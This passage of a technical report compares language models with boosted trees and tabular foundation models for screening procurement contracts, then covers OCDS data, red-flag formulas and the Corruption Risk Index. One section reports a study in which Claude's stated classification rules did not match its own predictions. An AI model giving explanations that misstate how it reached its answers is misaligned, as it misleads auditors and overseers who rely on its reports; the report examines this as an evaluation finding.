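| Numbers have too many digits | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
| Too many rows to label at once | Split the test rows over two or four messages | 0.42 with one message, 0.41 with two or four |
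| Too many columns | Mix the original columns into a varying number of new ones | Scores fell as columns increased |

For the overlap test, the researchers shifted every row of one class along the line between the two class averages. As the classes moved apart, logistic regression improved about four times as fast as Claude. Once the classes no longer overlapped, the classical methods succeeded, but Claude's accuracy was still less than halfway between that of always guessing the more common class and a perfect score.

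The copying test shows that Claude can find and read one column in a wide table. The test used only CSV, so it doesn't show whether CSV is as good as other formats. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) compared rows written as sentences with rows written as lists of names and values, using small GPT-4.1 models on 18 tables. The median difference in error was only 0.003.

Individual decisions are less stable than these averages suggest. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested seven language models, including GPT-6 Luna. Rewriting a row in another format changed 12% to 21% of each model's classifications, and reordering the columns changed 15% to 23%. Overall scores moved much less, because the changes corrected about as many mistakes as they introduced. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) found that renaming variables could change the size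 of a language model's prediction error by as much as 82%. In a screening system, reordering the columns could move a supplier from cleared to flagged.

The rounding test rules out long decimals as the cause, but not every problem with numbers. Language models still convert a rounded number into tokens, the small pieces of text they process. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on explaining tabular predictions, argues that this step loses information about magnitude.

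### The effect of more columns

To vary the number of columns, Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projection, which replaces the original columns with random mixtures of them:

z = xR

Here x is a row with D values, R is a grid of random numbers with D rows and d columns, and z is the new row with d values. Suppose a contract was open for 6 days and drew 1 bid. If the first column of R contains 0.2 and 0.7, the first new value is 6 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.9. If the second column contains 0.9 and 0.4, the second new value is 5.8. The researchers set d to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to D.

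Tables with more columns usually preserve more of the original information, so a good method should improve or stay level as columns are added. The classical methods did, with slopes between 0 and +0.012 per column. Claude's score fell by an average of 0.009 per column, and with about 16 or more columns it did no better than always guessing the majority class on most tables. However, the linear trend has a correlation of only −0.21, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation in Claude's scores.

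A second experiment gives cleaner evidence because it added columns without adding information or making the pattern harder. The researchers expanded 20 synthetic two-column tasks to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 columns, with every new column a mixture of the original two. The classical methods again stayed level or improved, while Claude's scores dropped quickly.

Garnelo and Czarnecki do not identify the mechanism, but the amount of arithmetic may contribute. One of their synthetic tables has 120 training rows and 30 test rows in each split. Comparing every test row with every training row takes 7,200 subtractions with two columns and 115,200 with 32. Claude could write at most 16,000 tokens per answer, too few to write out the larger comparison. But the workload cannot be the whole explanation, because splitting the test rows over four messages cut the work per message by three-quarters and did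 not help.

The experiments also removed most of the meaning from the columns, because the headers were numbers and a random mixture of days and bids has no everyday interpretation. When Bordt and colleagues replaced the column names in a new census table with labels such as X1 and rescaled the values, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to 57%. A language model's performance might therefore fall less on a procurement table with clear column names than it did on Garnelo and Czarnecki's tables.

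Their result agrees with an earlier one on different models. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 20 labelled examples of a synthetic task with a straight-line boundary between the classes. With two columns, both models were about as accurate as logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier. As columns were added, the GPT models' accuracy fell faster than that of the classical methods.

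### How Claude's predictions compare with classical ones

Garnelo and Czarnecki also looked for a classical method that makes the same predictions as Claude. For each two-column task, they gave Claude 60 labelled points and asked it to label a grid of 400 others. They compared its answers with those of 252 versions of classical models. A Gaussian process came closest, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of the grid. Here, it predicts a point's label mainly from the labelled points near it. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest point agreed on 91.0%. The best matches for another language model, Qwen3-235B, also relied on distance.

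On the tables with more columns, none of the 252 models matched Claude that closely. The best agreed with only 64.8% of its predictions. Letting each model fall back on the majority label, with a probability that could change with the number of columns, raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points, so Claude was not simply acting like one of these models with more frequent majority guesses.

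The two agreement figures are not fully comparable. On the grids, Garnelo and Czarnecki took the most common of ten answers for each point, which removes much of the random variation in Claude's output. On the wider tables, they used single answers. If Claude's answers vary between runs, no fixed model could match them perfectly, and the paper does not report how often Claude gave the same answer when asked again.

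If a language model predicts from nearby cases, a simple program may do the job equally well. The fraud comparison left this possibility open, and *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested it directly. On 19 tables, it gave four open-weight language models the same eight similar cases as a nearest-neighbour program. The program weighted each case's label by its closeness and averaged 85.5% accuracy. The best language model, Gemma 3-27B, averaged 85.3%, and the other three were 1.9 to 3.5 points behind the program. When the eight cases split evenly between two labels, Gemma beat the program by 3.6 points, which fits the pattern in the IEEE-CIS results.

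### Explanations that do not match the data

An official who flags a contract may have to explain why, and a language model can produce an explanation on request. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested such explanations on their 20 two-column tasks. They gave Claude 160 labelled points and asked it to label 40 more and explain its rule both in words and as a formula. They could then draw the formula's boundary and compare it with the true pattern.

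The stated rule did not match the data in 14 of the 20 tasks. In four of these, Claude's predictions were largely right even though its rule was wrong, so it cannot have followed that rule. In the other ten, both were wrong, which is weaker evidence of unfaithful explanation because Claude might have followed a bad rule and described it accurately. The researchers judged the matches by eye and asked only once per task.

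A fluent explanation is poor evidence of how a language model reached its answer. *Overlooked and Underutilized* similarly warns about using language models to explain the predictions of other tabular models, because the explanation may have no basis in the other model's calculations. Shapley values, by contrast, are calculated from the scoring model's own outputs, and an auditor can recalculate them.

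### The cost of putting a table in a prompt

Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate what their method would cost on a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns:

100,000 rows × 20 columns × 8 tokens per value = 16 million tokens

One attempt would cost $80 at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $5 per million input tokens. Making 25 attempts, as the researchers did for each small table, would cost $2,000, excluding output tokens.

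The table also would not fit in a prompt. The leading Claude models in the study accept at most one million tokens, which is only 6,250 rows if each row has 20 columns and takes 160 tokens. The 1.54 million Mexican contracts in the research that the OECD cites would need about 246 million tokens if each had 20 columns. Doubling the columns halves the number of past cases that fit. Retrieval avoids most of this problem by sending the model only a few similar cases.

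### Newer models and larger tables

The column experiments used only one language model, and Anthropic has since released several newer ones. The tables were also much smaller than a national contract register. Garnelo works at Fundamental Technologies, which sells a tabular foundation model called Nexus, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that general language models fail at this task. Bordt and colleagues, who worked at the University of Tübingen and Microsoft Research, found a consistent result, which makes it less likely that this interest explains the finding.

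The closest tests of newer models do not vary the number of columns, so they are not evidence for or against the decline. They do show that a gap in accuracy remains. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna to classify rows from ten public datasets, its average F1 was 62.5 out of 100, compared with 80.0 for LightGBM trained on all the labelled rows.

Broader evidence is scarce. In *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, Çelik and Purucker attribute this to the cost of running language models on hundreds of tables, the effect of format and the risk of memorised answers. They argue that a fair benchmark would need hidden data. Both work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, a rival tabular foundation model.

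The ban on tools limits how widely the result applies more than the choice of model does, because many people now use language models that can run code. But running code does not guarantee a good analysis. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) planted patterns in tables of 1,000 rows and gave six newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a Python tool. The models correctly answered 83.8% of questions about data errors, but only 41.9% of those about how the columns affected the outcome. A model that can run code can still avoid the problem with added columns by training a classifier instead of predicting the labels itself, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on the fraud datasets.

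## Where the gap narrows: few labels, models built for tables, and rules written by language models

In most of the comparisons so far, boosted trees learned from hundreds, thousands or millions of labelled rows. An integrity agency may have only a few dozen confirmed cases, and with so few, a language model's general knowledge can be more useful than the labels. When labels are plentiful, a language model can still help by improving a boosted-tree model or writing the code that trains one.

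### How many labelled rows a trained model needs

*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) measures how much labelled data a language model can replace. Its benchmark, TabLens, includes 24 well-known public datasets on subjects such as credit, health and crime. The language models were given the column names, a description of the task and up to 64 labelled rows. The main comparison was with TabPFN, a tabular foundation model that learned from the same number of rows. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

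| Labelled rows | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.725 | 0.763 | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| TabPFN | 0.500 | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.814 | 0.845 |

With no labels, both language models do slightly better than TabPFN does with eight. The three are almost level at 16 rows, and TabPFN leads from 32. Elsewhere the paper gives TabPFN's average at 16 rows as 0.736, which would put it clearly behind. Memorised answers probably don't explain the language models' scores, because on eight datasets published after October 2024, Qwen3-14B with 16 examples scored 0.731, compared with TabPFN's 0.693.

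There is less evidence on boosted trees. CatBoost's scores cover eight other datasets, which mix ordinary columns with free text. With the text removed, CatBoost scored 0.605 after 16 labelled rows and 0.670 after 32. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.640 with no labels, so CatBoost overtook it somewhere between 16 and 32 rows. Qwen3-14B scored 0.699 with 16 examples, which is higher than CatBoost scored with 32.

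Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit with newer language models, including GPT-6 Luna. With about 64 or more labelled rows, TabPFN-3.5 and conventional methods trained on the same rows matched or beat every language model. The study's ten datasets came from two earlier projects on learning from few rows, TabLLM and FeatLLM. In the 2023 TabLLM paper, Hegselmann and colleagues showed early on that language models can classify rows written as text when labels are scarce.

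Even a few dozen labelled rows can be hard to collect, because corruption is rare. If 1% of contracts are corrupt, a random sample of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no corrupt contracts. An agency would have to investigate about 800 contracts to find eight corrupt ones.

The scores obtained without labels are also somewhat inflated, because Grushina and colleagues reversed any ranking that did worse than chance, so a score of 0.4 became 0.6. An agency without labelled cases could not do this, because it could not tell that its ranking was worse than chance.

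### When column names and text help

Much of the language models' advantage with few labels came from the meaning of the columns. Without labelled rows, Qwen3-14B scored 0.596 when Grushina and colleagues hid the column names and the task description. Restoring the names raised the score to 0.678, and restoring both raised it to 0.733. With 64 labelled rows, the names and description together added only 0.026. Meaningful names are therefore most useful to an agency that has hardly any confirmed cases.

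Free text can help more, depending on what it contains. Grushina and colleagues state that language models without labels beat TabPFN with 16 labelled rows on datasets with text. On average, this was true only when the ordinary columns were removed, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 0.687 and TabPFN 0.542. With all columns present, TabPFN led 0.733 to 0.677.

GPT-4o-mini did best at identifying the topic of medical papers from their titles and abstracts, where the text almost states the answer. It did much worse on fake job adverts, the only one of the eight datasets about fraudulent listings. It scored 0.623 without labels, while TabPFN scored 0.895 with 16 labelled rows. TabPFN did just as well without the adverts' text, so the useful evidence was in the other columns.

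Grushina and colleagues also propose using intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways the rows vary, to decide when to use a language model without labels. On synthetic tables, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 0.602 at a dimensionality of about 5 to 0.516 at about 32. They recommend collecting labels when dimensionality is above about 9.

This threshold is weak evidence about contract data. The synthetic tables had no meaningful column names, and the prompts contained neither a task description nor labelled examples, so the language model had no information about which rows belonged to which class. Reversing the below-chance rankings raises the average score of random guesses above 0.5. Random guesses are also more likely to resemble the true pattern when there are few dimensions, so the decline might appear even if the language model was guessing at random.

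### Models pretrained on tables

TabPFN was trained to predict from synthetic tables, so it learned general patterns in tables, not facts about corruption or credit. Its lead at 32 and 64 rows is therefore not a success for language models. It can't make a prediction without labelled rows, so its first score in the table above is set to chance.

During pretraining, a program generates a random rule that connects some columns to a label, uses the rule to create a table, and hides some of the labels. The network predicts the hidden labels from the rest of the table, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. After many such tables, the weights stay fixed. A user then supplies a real table of labelled rows and some new rows, and the network returns a probability for each new row. TabICL, another tabular foundation model, works in broadly the same way.

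In theory, a network trained this way approximates an average over all the rules that could have produced the table:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, h) × P(h | D)

Here D is the labelled table, x is the new row, y is its label and h is a possible rule. Suppose there are only two rules, equally likely at the start. Under the first, a contract is corrupt with probability 0.9 if it had a single bidder and 0.1 otherwise. The second assigns the same probabilities based on whether the contract had short notice. The only labelled contract had a single bidder and long notice, and it was corrupt. This makes the first rule nine times as likely as the second, so their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. For a new contract with a single bidder and long notice, the predicted probability of corruption is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. TabPFN approximates this kind of calculation for a very large number of rules without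 listing them.

The method suits small tables because the network has already learned what useful patterns tend to look like. Its advantage on large tables is less certain. The tabular networks' narrow lead over boosting on TabArena, described earlier, was measured on tables of at most about 150,000 rows. Doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples the computation needed for ordinary attention, the operation these networks use to compare rows. The network also needs the labelled rows, or a stored summary of them, whenever it makes a prediction, whereas a boosted-tree model needs them only during training.

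Developers are working on how tabular foundation models handle large tables and text. *FlexTab* (2026) compresses each row into a single token, so the network has less to compare. It ranked first on two collections of tables with a lot of meaningful text, so language models may not keep their advantage on such data. A tabular foundation model has no decision trees for an auditor to read, but the auditor can rerun it with the same weights and labelled table, and can calculate Shapley values from its outputs.

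### Anomaly detection with few or no labels

An agency with very few confirmed cases can also search for anomalies, rows that don't fit the usual pattern. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 methods on 61 datasets of several kinds, including tables. One experiment varied the share of training anomalies that were labeled. The table gives the results for the tabular datasets as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision.

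| Method | 1% labelled | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| XGBoost | 0.241 | 0.622 | 0.795 | 0.858 |
| DevNet | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.722 |

DevNet, a neural network designed to learn from a few known anomalies, leads at 1%, but CatBoost is ahead at 10%. At 1%, XGBoost scores below 0.365, the median for methods that use no labels. All the methods ran with default settings, and tuning might have helped XGBoost. Even so, an agency with few labels should compare several boosting packages before concluding that boosted trees don't work.

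Tabular foundation models did well here too. With five labelled anomalies per dataset, one called LimiX scored 0.641, while PReNet, a specialised anomaly detector, scored 0.578. Yao and colleagues gave these models the labelled anomalies as bad cases and every unlabelled row as normal, a simple form of positive-unlabelled learning. CatBoost and the foundation models also handled new kinds of anomaly in testing better than the specialised networks did.

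Wrong labels did more damage when normal rows were labeled as anomalies than when anomalies were labeled as normal, partly because normal rows far outnumber anomalies. Among 10,000 contracts, 100 of them corrupt, a 5% error rate in each group would label 495 clean contracts as corrupt and only five corrupt contracts as clean. Most of the contracts labeled corrupt would then be clean. This gives an agency that trains a model on sanctions a reason to check that its recorded cases are sound before looking for more.

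Yao and colleagues did not test language models on tables. The best-developed language-model method is AnoLLM, from Amazon, which Tsai, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *AnoLLM*, built by fine-tuning small language models on normal rows written as text. The score for a new row measures how improbable its values are:

score = −[ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... ]

Each p is the probability the model assigns to a piece of the row's text, given the pieces before it. If the model assigns "bids received is 1" a probability of 0.2 and "days open is 6" a probability of 0.05, the score is 1.6 + 3.0 = 4.6. A more ordinary contract, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.25, scores 2.3.

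AnoLLM makes these scores more reliable in two ways. It averages them over 21 random column orders, and it divides the score of each free-text column by the text's length so that long descriptions don't look suspicious merely for being long. *CausalTAD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random orders with one based on which columns are likely to influence others.

AnoLLM did better than the other methods tested on six datasets with mixed column types, including ones on fake job adverts and e-commerce fraud. On 30 mostly numeric datasets, it only matched the best of them, including a nearest-neighbour method. Similarly, in *Anomaly Detection of Tabular Data Using LLMs* (2024), GPT-4 matched leading detectors on the same collection without fine-tuning.

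AnoLLM was not compared with any boosted-tree classifier, because the task provides no labelled anomalies. It was also trained only on rows known to be normal, and a procurement agency rarely has such a dataset.

Most anomaly-detection benchmarks leave out the descriptions an expert would use, so *ReTabAD* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) assembled 20 tabular datasets with explanations of the columns and the subject. Zhang and colleagues used these datasets to test typed decision models, a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The prompts described the data and gave statistics for normal rows.

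One of the decision models, Kev-27B, had the highest average area under the ROC curve, 0.812. GPT-6 Luna, an ordinary language model, scored 0.773. The best conventional detector, a nearest-neighbour method trained on normal rows, scored 0.788, though its average covers only 19 of the 20 datasets. This is one of the better results for language models on tables, and the task had no labelled anomalies to train a boosted tree on.

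Decision models are also cheap. Two commercial ones, Jev and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, cost $16 and $37 per million rows on this task. They share the sensitivity to a table's format and column order described earlier. In a separate classification task, reversing the order of the possible answers changed 23% of GPT-6 Luna Decisions' classifications.

The decision models' probabilities at least help to identify the unstable cases. Rewriting the table changed only 1% to 3% of the classifications in each model's most confident quarter. The figure for GPT-6 Luna was 20%, with confidence measured by asking the same question ten times. An agency could send the less confident decisions to a person, although a stable decision can still be wrong.

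A medical insurance claim can have no unusual values and still break a written regulation, so a method that looks only for rare values would miss it. *Integrating Data Validation with Large Language Models for Regulation-Guided Tabular Anomaly Detection*, by Huang, Cai and colleagues, addresses cases like this, where auditors compare records with regulations. Language models are well suited to reading the regulations, and ordinary data checks can then test every row.

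### Rules for a frozen fraud detector

A language model can also correct a boosted-tree model without replacing it. *Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on an eBay detector for unauthorised payments, which combined 2,219 boosted trees with a random forest and used 500 columns. The training data lacked outcomes for suspicious payments that earlier filters had blocked, a familiar problem in public enforcement. For testing, the study used a small group of payments that eBay had approved regardless of their scores. An audit office could create a similar test set by auditing some contracts at random.

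The method works in four steps.

1. A program summarises the detector's trees and uses Shapley values to find columns that contribute little to the scores of fraudulent payments, or even lower them.
2. Three open-weight language models read this summary, but not the payments themselves. In each of ten runs, each model proposes 50 rules based mainly on the neglected columns.
3. Ordinary code tests the rules on past payments. It discards those that refer to columns that don't exist, or whose matching payments are no more fraudulent than average.
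4. The remaining rules adjust the detector's score, and the results are averaged over the runs.

One rule flags payments from buyers in certain segments when the same address has many recent failed transactions. The language model's explanation is that repeated failures suggest someone is testing stolen cards. In the calibration data, payments that matched the rule were about 72 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average payment.

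The adjustment uses each rule's lift among payments that already score highly:

new score = σ(logit(p) + Σ log(lift))

Here p is the payment's percentile in the original ranking, logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and σ reverses that conversion. A payment at the 90th percentile has odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If it matches one rule with a lift of 2, the odds double to 18 and the score becomes 18/19, or about 0.95. A final table converts the score back to the detector's scale, so the old cut-off still works. Switching off the rules restores the original scores exactly.

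The table shows how this compared with retraining, in percentage points relative to the unchanged detector.

| Change | Recall at equal precision | Precision at equal recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' rules | +2.26 | +1.60 |
| One more round of boosting | −7.69 | −2.85 |
| Full retraining | −46.39 | −41.73 |

At one typical cut-off, the rules raised recall from 52.4% to 54.0% and precision from 38.0% to 38.7%. These improvements are small, but they required no change to the detector. Retraining did badly because the new data had the same bias as the old. Qu and colleagues did not try retraining methods that correct for this bias, so the comparison probably understates how well retraining can work.

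The researchers also added rules to an older eBay production model, using one month of data to set them up. Over the next seven months, precision at equal recall was 5.64 points higher on average. On a public bank-account benchmark without the selection bias, the rules made almost no difference.

The results still depended mainly on the boosted trees. When Qu and colleagues ranked payments only by the number of rules each one matched, recall at equal precision fell by 24.76 points. The benefit of the rules also varied greatly with the language model that wrote them. The model that helped most at eBay mostly reduced recall on the public benchmark. The model that did best on the benchmark slightly reduced recall at eBay, where 44% of the rules it proposed named columns that did not exist.

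It remains unclear whether the job needed a language model. Programs have long been able to search past cases for combinations of conditions associated with fraud, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their study's main gap is the lack of a comparison with such programs. They also ran every test on historical data, so fraudsters had no chance to adapt. An auditor can read and test each rule, but a final score is harder to explain because it averages the effects of 25 sets of rules.

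### Language models that build the classifier

A language model can do more of the design work and still leave the scoring to a simpler program. In FeatLLM, for example, a language model proposes rules, each rule becomes a yes-or-no column, and a small classifier is trained on those columns. Grushina and colleagues compared FeatLLM with asking GPT-4o-mini for each answer directly. With no labelled rows, FeatLLM scored 0.703 and direct prompting 0.728. With 64 labelled rows, the scores were 0.789 and 0.793, so using readable rules barely reduced accuracy. Asking GPT-4o-mini to write a complete decision tree from the task description alone worked much worse, scoring 0.594.

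In *SAGE*, the fraud study discussed earlier, much of Claude Opus 4.7's performance as a coding agent came from testing and revision. To improve its score, the agent could change the columns, the weight given to fraud and the cut-off, the same choices a human modeller makes.

Without confirmed anomalies, an agent has no such score to improve. *AutoAnoEval*, by Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, uses a language model's reasoning to help choose a detector in this situation. *LLM as Detector* (2026) instead has a language model write the detector as a program, based on examples of normal rows. An agency could read either detector's code, but it would still need some confirmed cases to test whether the detector works.

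An agent that trains a boosted-tree model produces the same kind of file that a human modeller would. The file contains the columns, the thresholds and the value of every leaf. With this file, the training data and the code that prepared the data, an auditor can rebuild the model, rescore any contract and calculate Shapley values without the language model. The saved model will keep giving the same row the same score, even though the agent might write different code if asked again.

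An auditor can also look for mistakes in the agent's design. For example, the list of columns would show if a model meant to screen tenders before the award uses the award price. It is harder to see when an agent that tries hundreds of versions has found one that does well on the test contracts by luck. To guard against this, the agency can hide a later year of contracts from the agent and test the final model on them once.

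## Turning procurement notices into usable tables

All of these methods start from a finished table with one row per contract and consistent columns. Governments seldom publish procurement data that way. One purchase can produce several notices over months or years, and someone has to combine and correct them and link them to other records. Mistakes at this stage affect both boosted trees and language models.

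*Red Flags Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Curbing Corruption in Procurement project led by academics at the University of Sussex and Central European University, describes how researchers turn procurement notices into tables. They first find out which public bodies must publish notices, and above what contract value. They collect the notices from government websites, match each item to a standard field, and decide which version to keep when two notices disagree. They then look for impossible values, such as a highway contract worth €5, and check that their program has collected every notice and read it correctly.

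### One purchase in the Open Contracting Data Standard

The Open Contracting Data Standard (OCDS) is a common format for publishing this information. Under the rules in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Release Reference*, a government publishes a new "release" whenever information about a purchase changes. All the releases for one purchase have the same ID. The invented road-salt contract from Northvale District might produce five:

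| Stage | Date | New information |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2 February | Budget of €250,000 |
| Tender | 2 March | Open method, estimate of €240,000, bids due by 8 March |
| Award | 13 March | One bidder, supplier's ID, price of €238,800 |
| Contract | 20 March | Date of signature, contract value of €238,800 |
| Amendment | 15 June | Contract value raised to €298,500 |

To get a single row, a program merges the releases into a "record", which the Open Contracting Partnership's *Schema for an Open Contracting Release* defines as a summary of information from several points in time. A record that keeps only the latest values would give the contract value as €298,500 and lose the original figure. It would also lose earlier deadlines. If Northvale had extended its six-day deadline to 16 days on the last afternoon, the row would show 16 days, although firms that looked at the tender in the first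 week saw six.

The separate releases preserve this history, because publishers are not allowed to edit a release once it is out. They also make it easy to leave out columns that would still be empty at screening time. To screen tenders on 2 March, a modeller can merge only the releases dated up to then. The resulting row has the method, the estimate and the deadline, but no bid count, so a model for that date can't use the single-bid flag.

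Publishers can repeat all the information in each release or give only the changes. If a publisher gives only the changes, a missing bid count in the June release means the count has not changed, but a program that treats the release as a complete row will wrongly record it as unknown.

OCDS also leaves most fields optional. A release must have the purchase's ID, its own ID, a date, a stage and the type of process, and a tender must have an ID. The number of bidders, the estimated value and the closing date are optional, so a file can follow the standard and still be useless for detecting single bids. Curbing Corruption in Procurement makes the more general point that OCDS sets the format of the data, but the data is usually only as good as its original source.

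### Red flags as formulas

Salazar lists 73 red flags and the OCDS fields that each one needs. The table applies five of them to Northvale.

| Red flag | OCDS fields | Test | Northvale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bid | `tender/numberOfTenderers`, `tender/procurementMethod` | Bids = 1 in an open tender | 1 bid |
| Short notice | `tender/tenderPeriod/startDate` and `endDate` | End date − start date < legal minimum | 6 days < 15 |
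| Price close to estimate | `awards/value`, `tender/value` | Award ÷ estimate ≥ 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Large price increase | `contracts/value`, `awards/value` | (Contract − award) ÷ award > 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Dominant supplier | `buyer/id`, `awards/suppliers/id`, `awards/value` | Supplier's awards ÷ all the buyer's awards > 0.50 | 0.60 |

The formula for short notice is Salazar's, and the legal minimum depends on the country and the purchasing method. The other formulas are simplified flags from the same list. All the cut-offs here are invented. The 60% share is also invented, and assumes that Northvale awarded €1 million in contracts that year, €600,000 of it to this supplier.

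Some flags depend on earlier values of a field. One compares the fee for taking part in a tender with the fee in the previous release, to catch a buyer who raises it to discourage bidders. A file that contains only the latest fee is not enough to calculate this flag.

The Open Contracting Partnership offers a free program, Cardinal, that calculates some of the flags from OCDS data. Salazar reports that its developers had to add settings for local exceptions, such as which purchasing methods to exclude and which thresholds to change, so two agencies can run it on the same contracts and get different flags.

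### The Corruption Risk Index

An index combines the flags into one score:

CRI = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ... + wₙfₙ

Each f is a flag, coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each w is a weight. If the weights add up to 1, the score runs from 0 to 1. The best-known example is the Corruption Risk Index, which Fazekas, Tóth and King published in 2016. According to Salazar, its weights come from regression rather than an analyst's judgment.

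A regression needs an outcome to predict, and confirmed corruption is too rare and too poorly recorded to be convenient. As Gnaldi and Del Sarto (2023), in *Validating corruption risk measures*, explain, later work by Fazekas and colleagues tested red flags by how well they predicted single bidding:

log-odds of a single bid = a + b₁ × short notice + b₂ × quick decision + ...

A larger b means the flag is more strongly associated with single bidding, and an index can give such flags more weight. The exercise needs only procurement data, so almost any country can repeat it. But Gnaldi and Del Sarto object that this approach treats a single bid as if it were certainly corrupt. A separate test is needed to show whether the flags are associated with outside evidence of corruption.

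Suppose an index gives a single bid a weight of 0.4, short notice 0.3, a very quick decision 0.2 and an unpublished call for tenders 0.1. Northvale published its call and took five days to decide, which is too slow to be flagged, so only the single bid and short notice count and the contract scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

Now suppose an official left the bid count blank. Treating the blank as "no flag" gives a score of 0.3. Dropping the flag and rescaling the remaining weights gives 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. Treating the blank as suspicious in itself brings the score back to 0.7. All three choices are defensible, and they could put the contract in very different places on a ranked list.

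A single score can also hide what kind of risk a contract carries. Gnaldi and Del Sarto analysed 15 red flags in Italy's national contracts database and found that the flags fell into separate groups that measured different risks. Two buyers with the same score may therefore need different audits.

### How missing bid counts distort the flags

Salazar's guide lets an analyst take the number of bids from a reported total, a list of bidders or the individual bids. These counts often differ. Curbing Corruption in Procurement found that buyers often record only the winner's name, so counting names gives too few bidders and makes competitive tenders look like single-bid ones. The project recommends asking buyers to enter a number instead, which takes less effort than typing every company's name.

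Missing bid counts do more harm when they aren't missing at random. Suppose a buyer holds 1,000 open tenders and 250 attract a single bid, a rate of 25%. If the buyer leaves out the count for 200 tenders chosen at random, the rate among the other 800 should still be about 25%. But if 150 of those 200 were single-bid tenders, only 100 single-bid tenders remain among the 800, and the rate falls to 12.5%. The buyer then looks better than one with the same results that reports every count.

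The analyst can at least calculate the possible range. If none of the 200 tenders had only one bid, the true rate would be 100 of 1,000, or 10%. If all of them did, it would be 300 of 1,000, or 30%. Publishing that range would be more honest than publishing 12.5%, although the range might be too wide to rank buyers.

Curbing Corruption in Procurement warns that researchers often can't tell whether officials are hiding deals or just slow to upload them. Some gaps appear only after the work has started. In Tanzania, the project's first check found thousands of records, similar numbers of calls for tender and contract awards, and ID numbers that seemed to connect them. The IDs turned out not to match, and the researchers could not link most calls to an award. Without that link, researchers can't calculate the price-to-estimate ratio or the time taken to decide.

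### From eForms to the EU data space

The EU has a more standardised system, but it covers only part of the market. Buyers submit notices in a format called eForms. Notices for contracts above certain values appear on Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), the EU's public tender website. In September 2024 the European Commission launched the Public Procurement Data Space (PPDS) to combine TED with national data, including data on smaller contracts.

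Marc Christopher Schmidt, the Commission's policy lead, told Cities Today (*Europe’s new procurement platform sets stage for city-level access*) that only 20% of procurement notices reach the EU platform, because EU law requires publication only above the value thresholds. The other 80% are spread over national and regional systems, and the Commission admitted in 2023 that they were difficult or impossible to reuse (quoted in Sanchez-Graells, *Digital procurement, PPDS and multi-speed datafication*).

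The missing 80% consists mainly of smaller contracts, so it is not a random sample, and this affects some of the most useful red flags. For example, a buyer can avoid EU-wide competition by splitting one large purchase into several that fall just below the threshold. None of these smaller purchases has to appear on TED, and a model trained only on TED data cannot detect the split.

The PPDS is filling this gap slowly. *Leveraging the EU Public Procurement Data Space* (Bozzay, 2026), a July presentation for the OECD, lists Austria, Finland, Germany and Norway as connected. The OECD is helping Cyprus, Italy, Latvia, Portugal and Slovakia join through a project that runs until September 2027. Each country has to pay for its own connection, and *The Future of Public Procurement*, from EIPA, a European training institute for public officials, warns that this could make coverage uneven. A difference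 between two countries in the PPDS may then reflect what each one uploads.

The PPDS checks every notice for completeness, validity, consistency and accuracy. Bozzay gives Latvia's figure on 27 July 2026 as 44.4% but doesn't give a scale, so it can't be read as the share of missing fields. In another presentation, *PPDS*, Schmidt and Hauser (2026) propose addressing quality problems at the source by improving how officials enter the data.

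Officials have little reason to enter data carefully if nobody uses it. The Open Contracting Partnership's *A digital backbone for EU’s procurement vision* (2026) argues that eForms failed for this reason. Most countries did only enough to comply, few use their own eForms data, and finding out who bought what from whom still takes real effort in most countries. The organisation wants systems to fill in award notices automatically from the contract. It also wants bad data to have consequences, and cites Britain, where the standstill period between an award decision and the signing of the contract depends on a complete notice.

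### Matching suppliers to other registers

Several red flags need information that procurement notices don't contain, such as who owns a supplier or whether it has been sanctioned. To add it, an analyst must find the same company in another register, which is called record linkage. Linkage is easy when both sources use the same official ID. In a sample purchase in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Record Reference*, the buyer's ID is GB-COH-09506232, which combines a code for the British company register with the company's number there.

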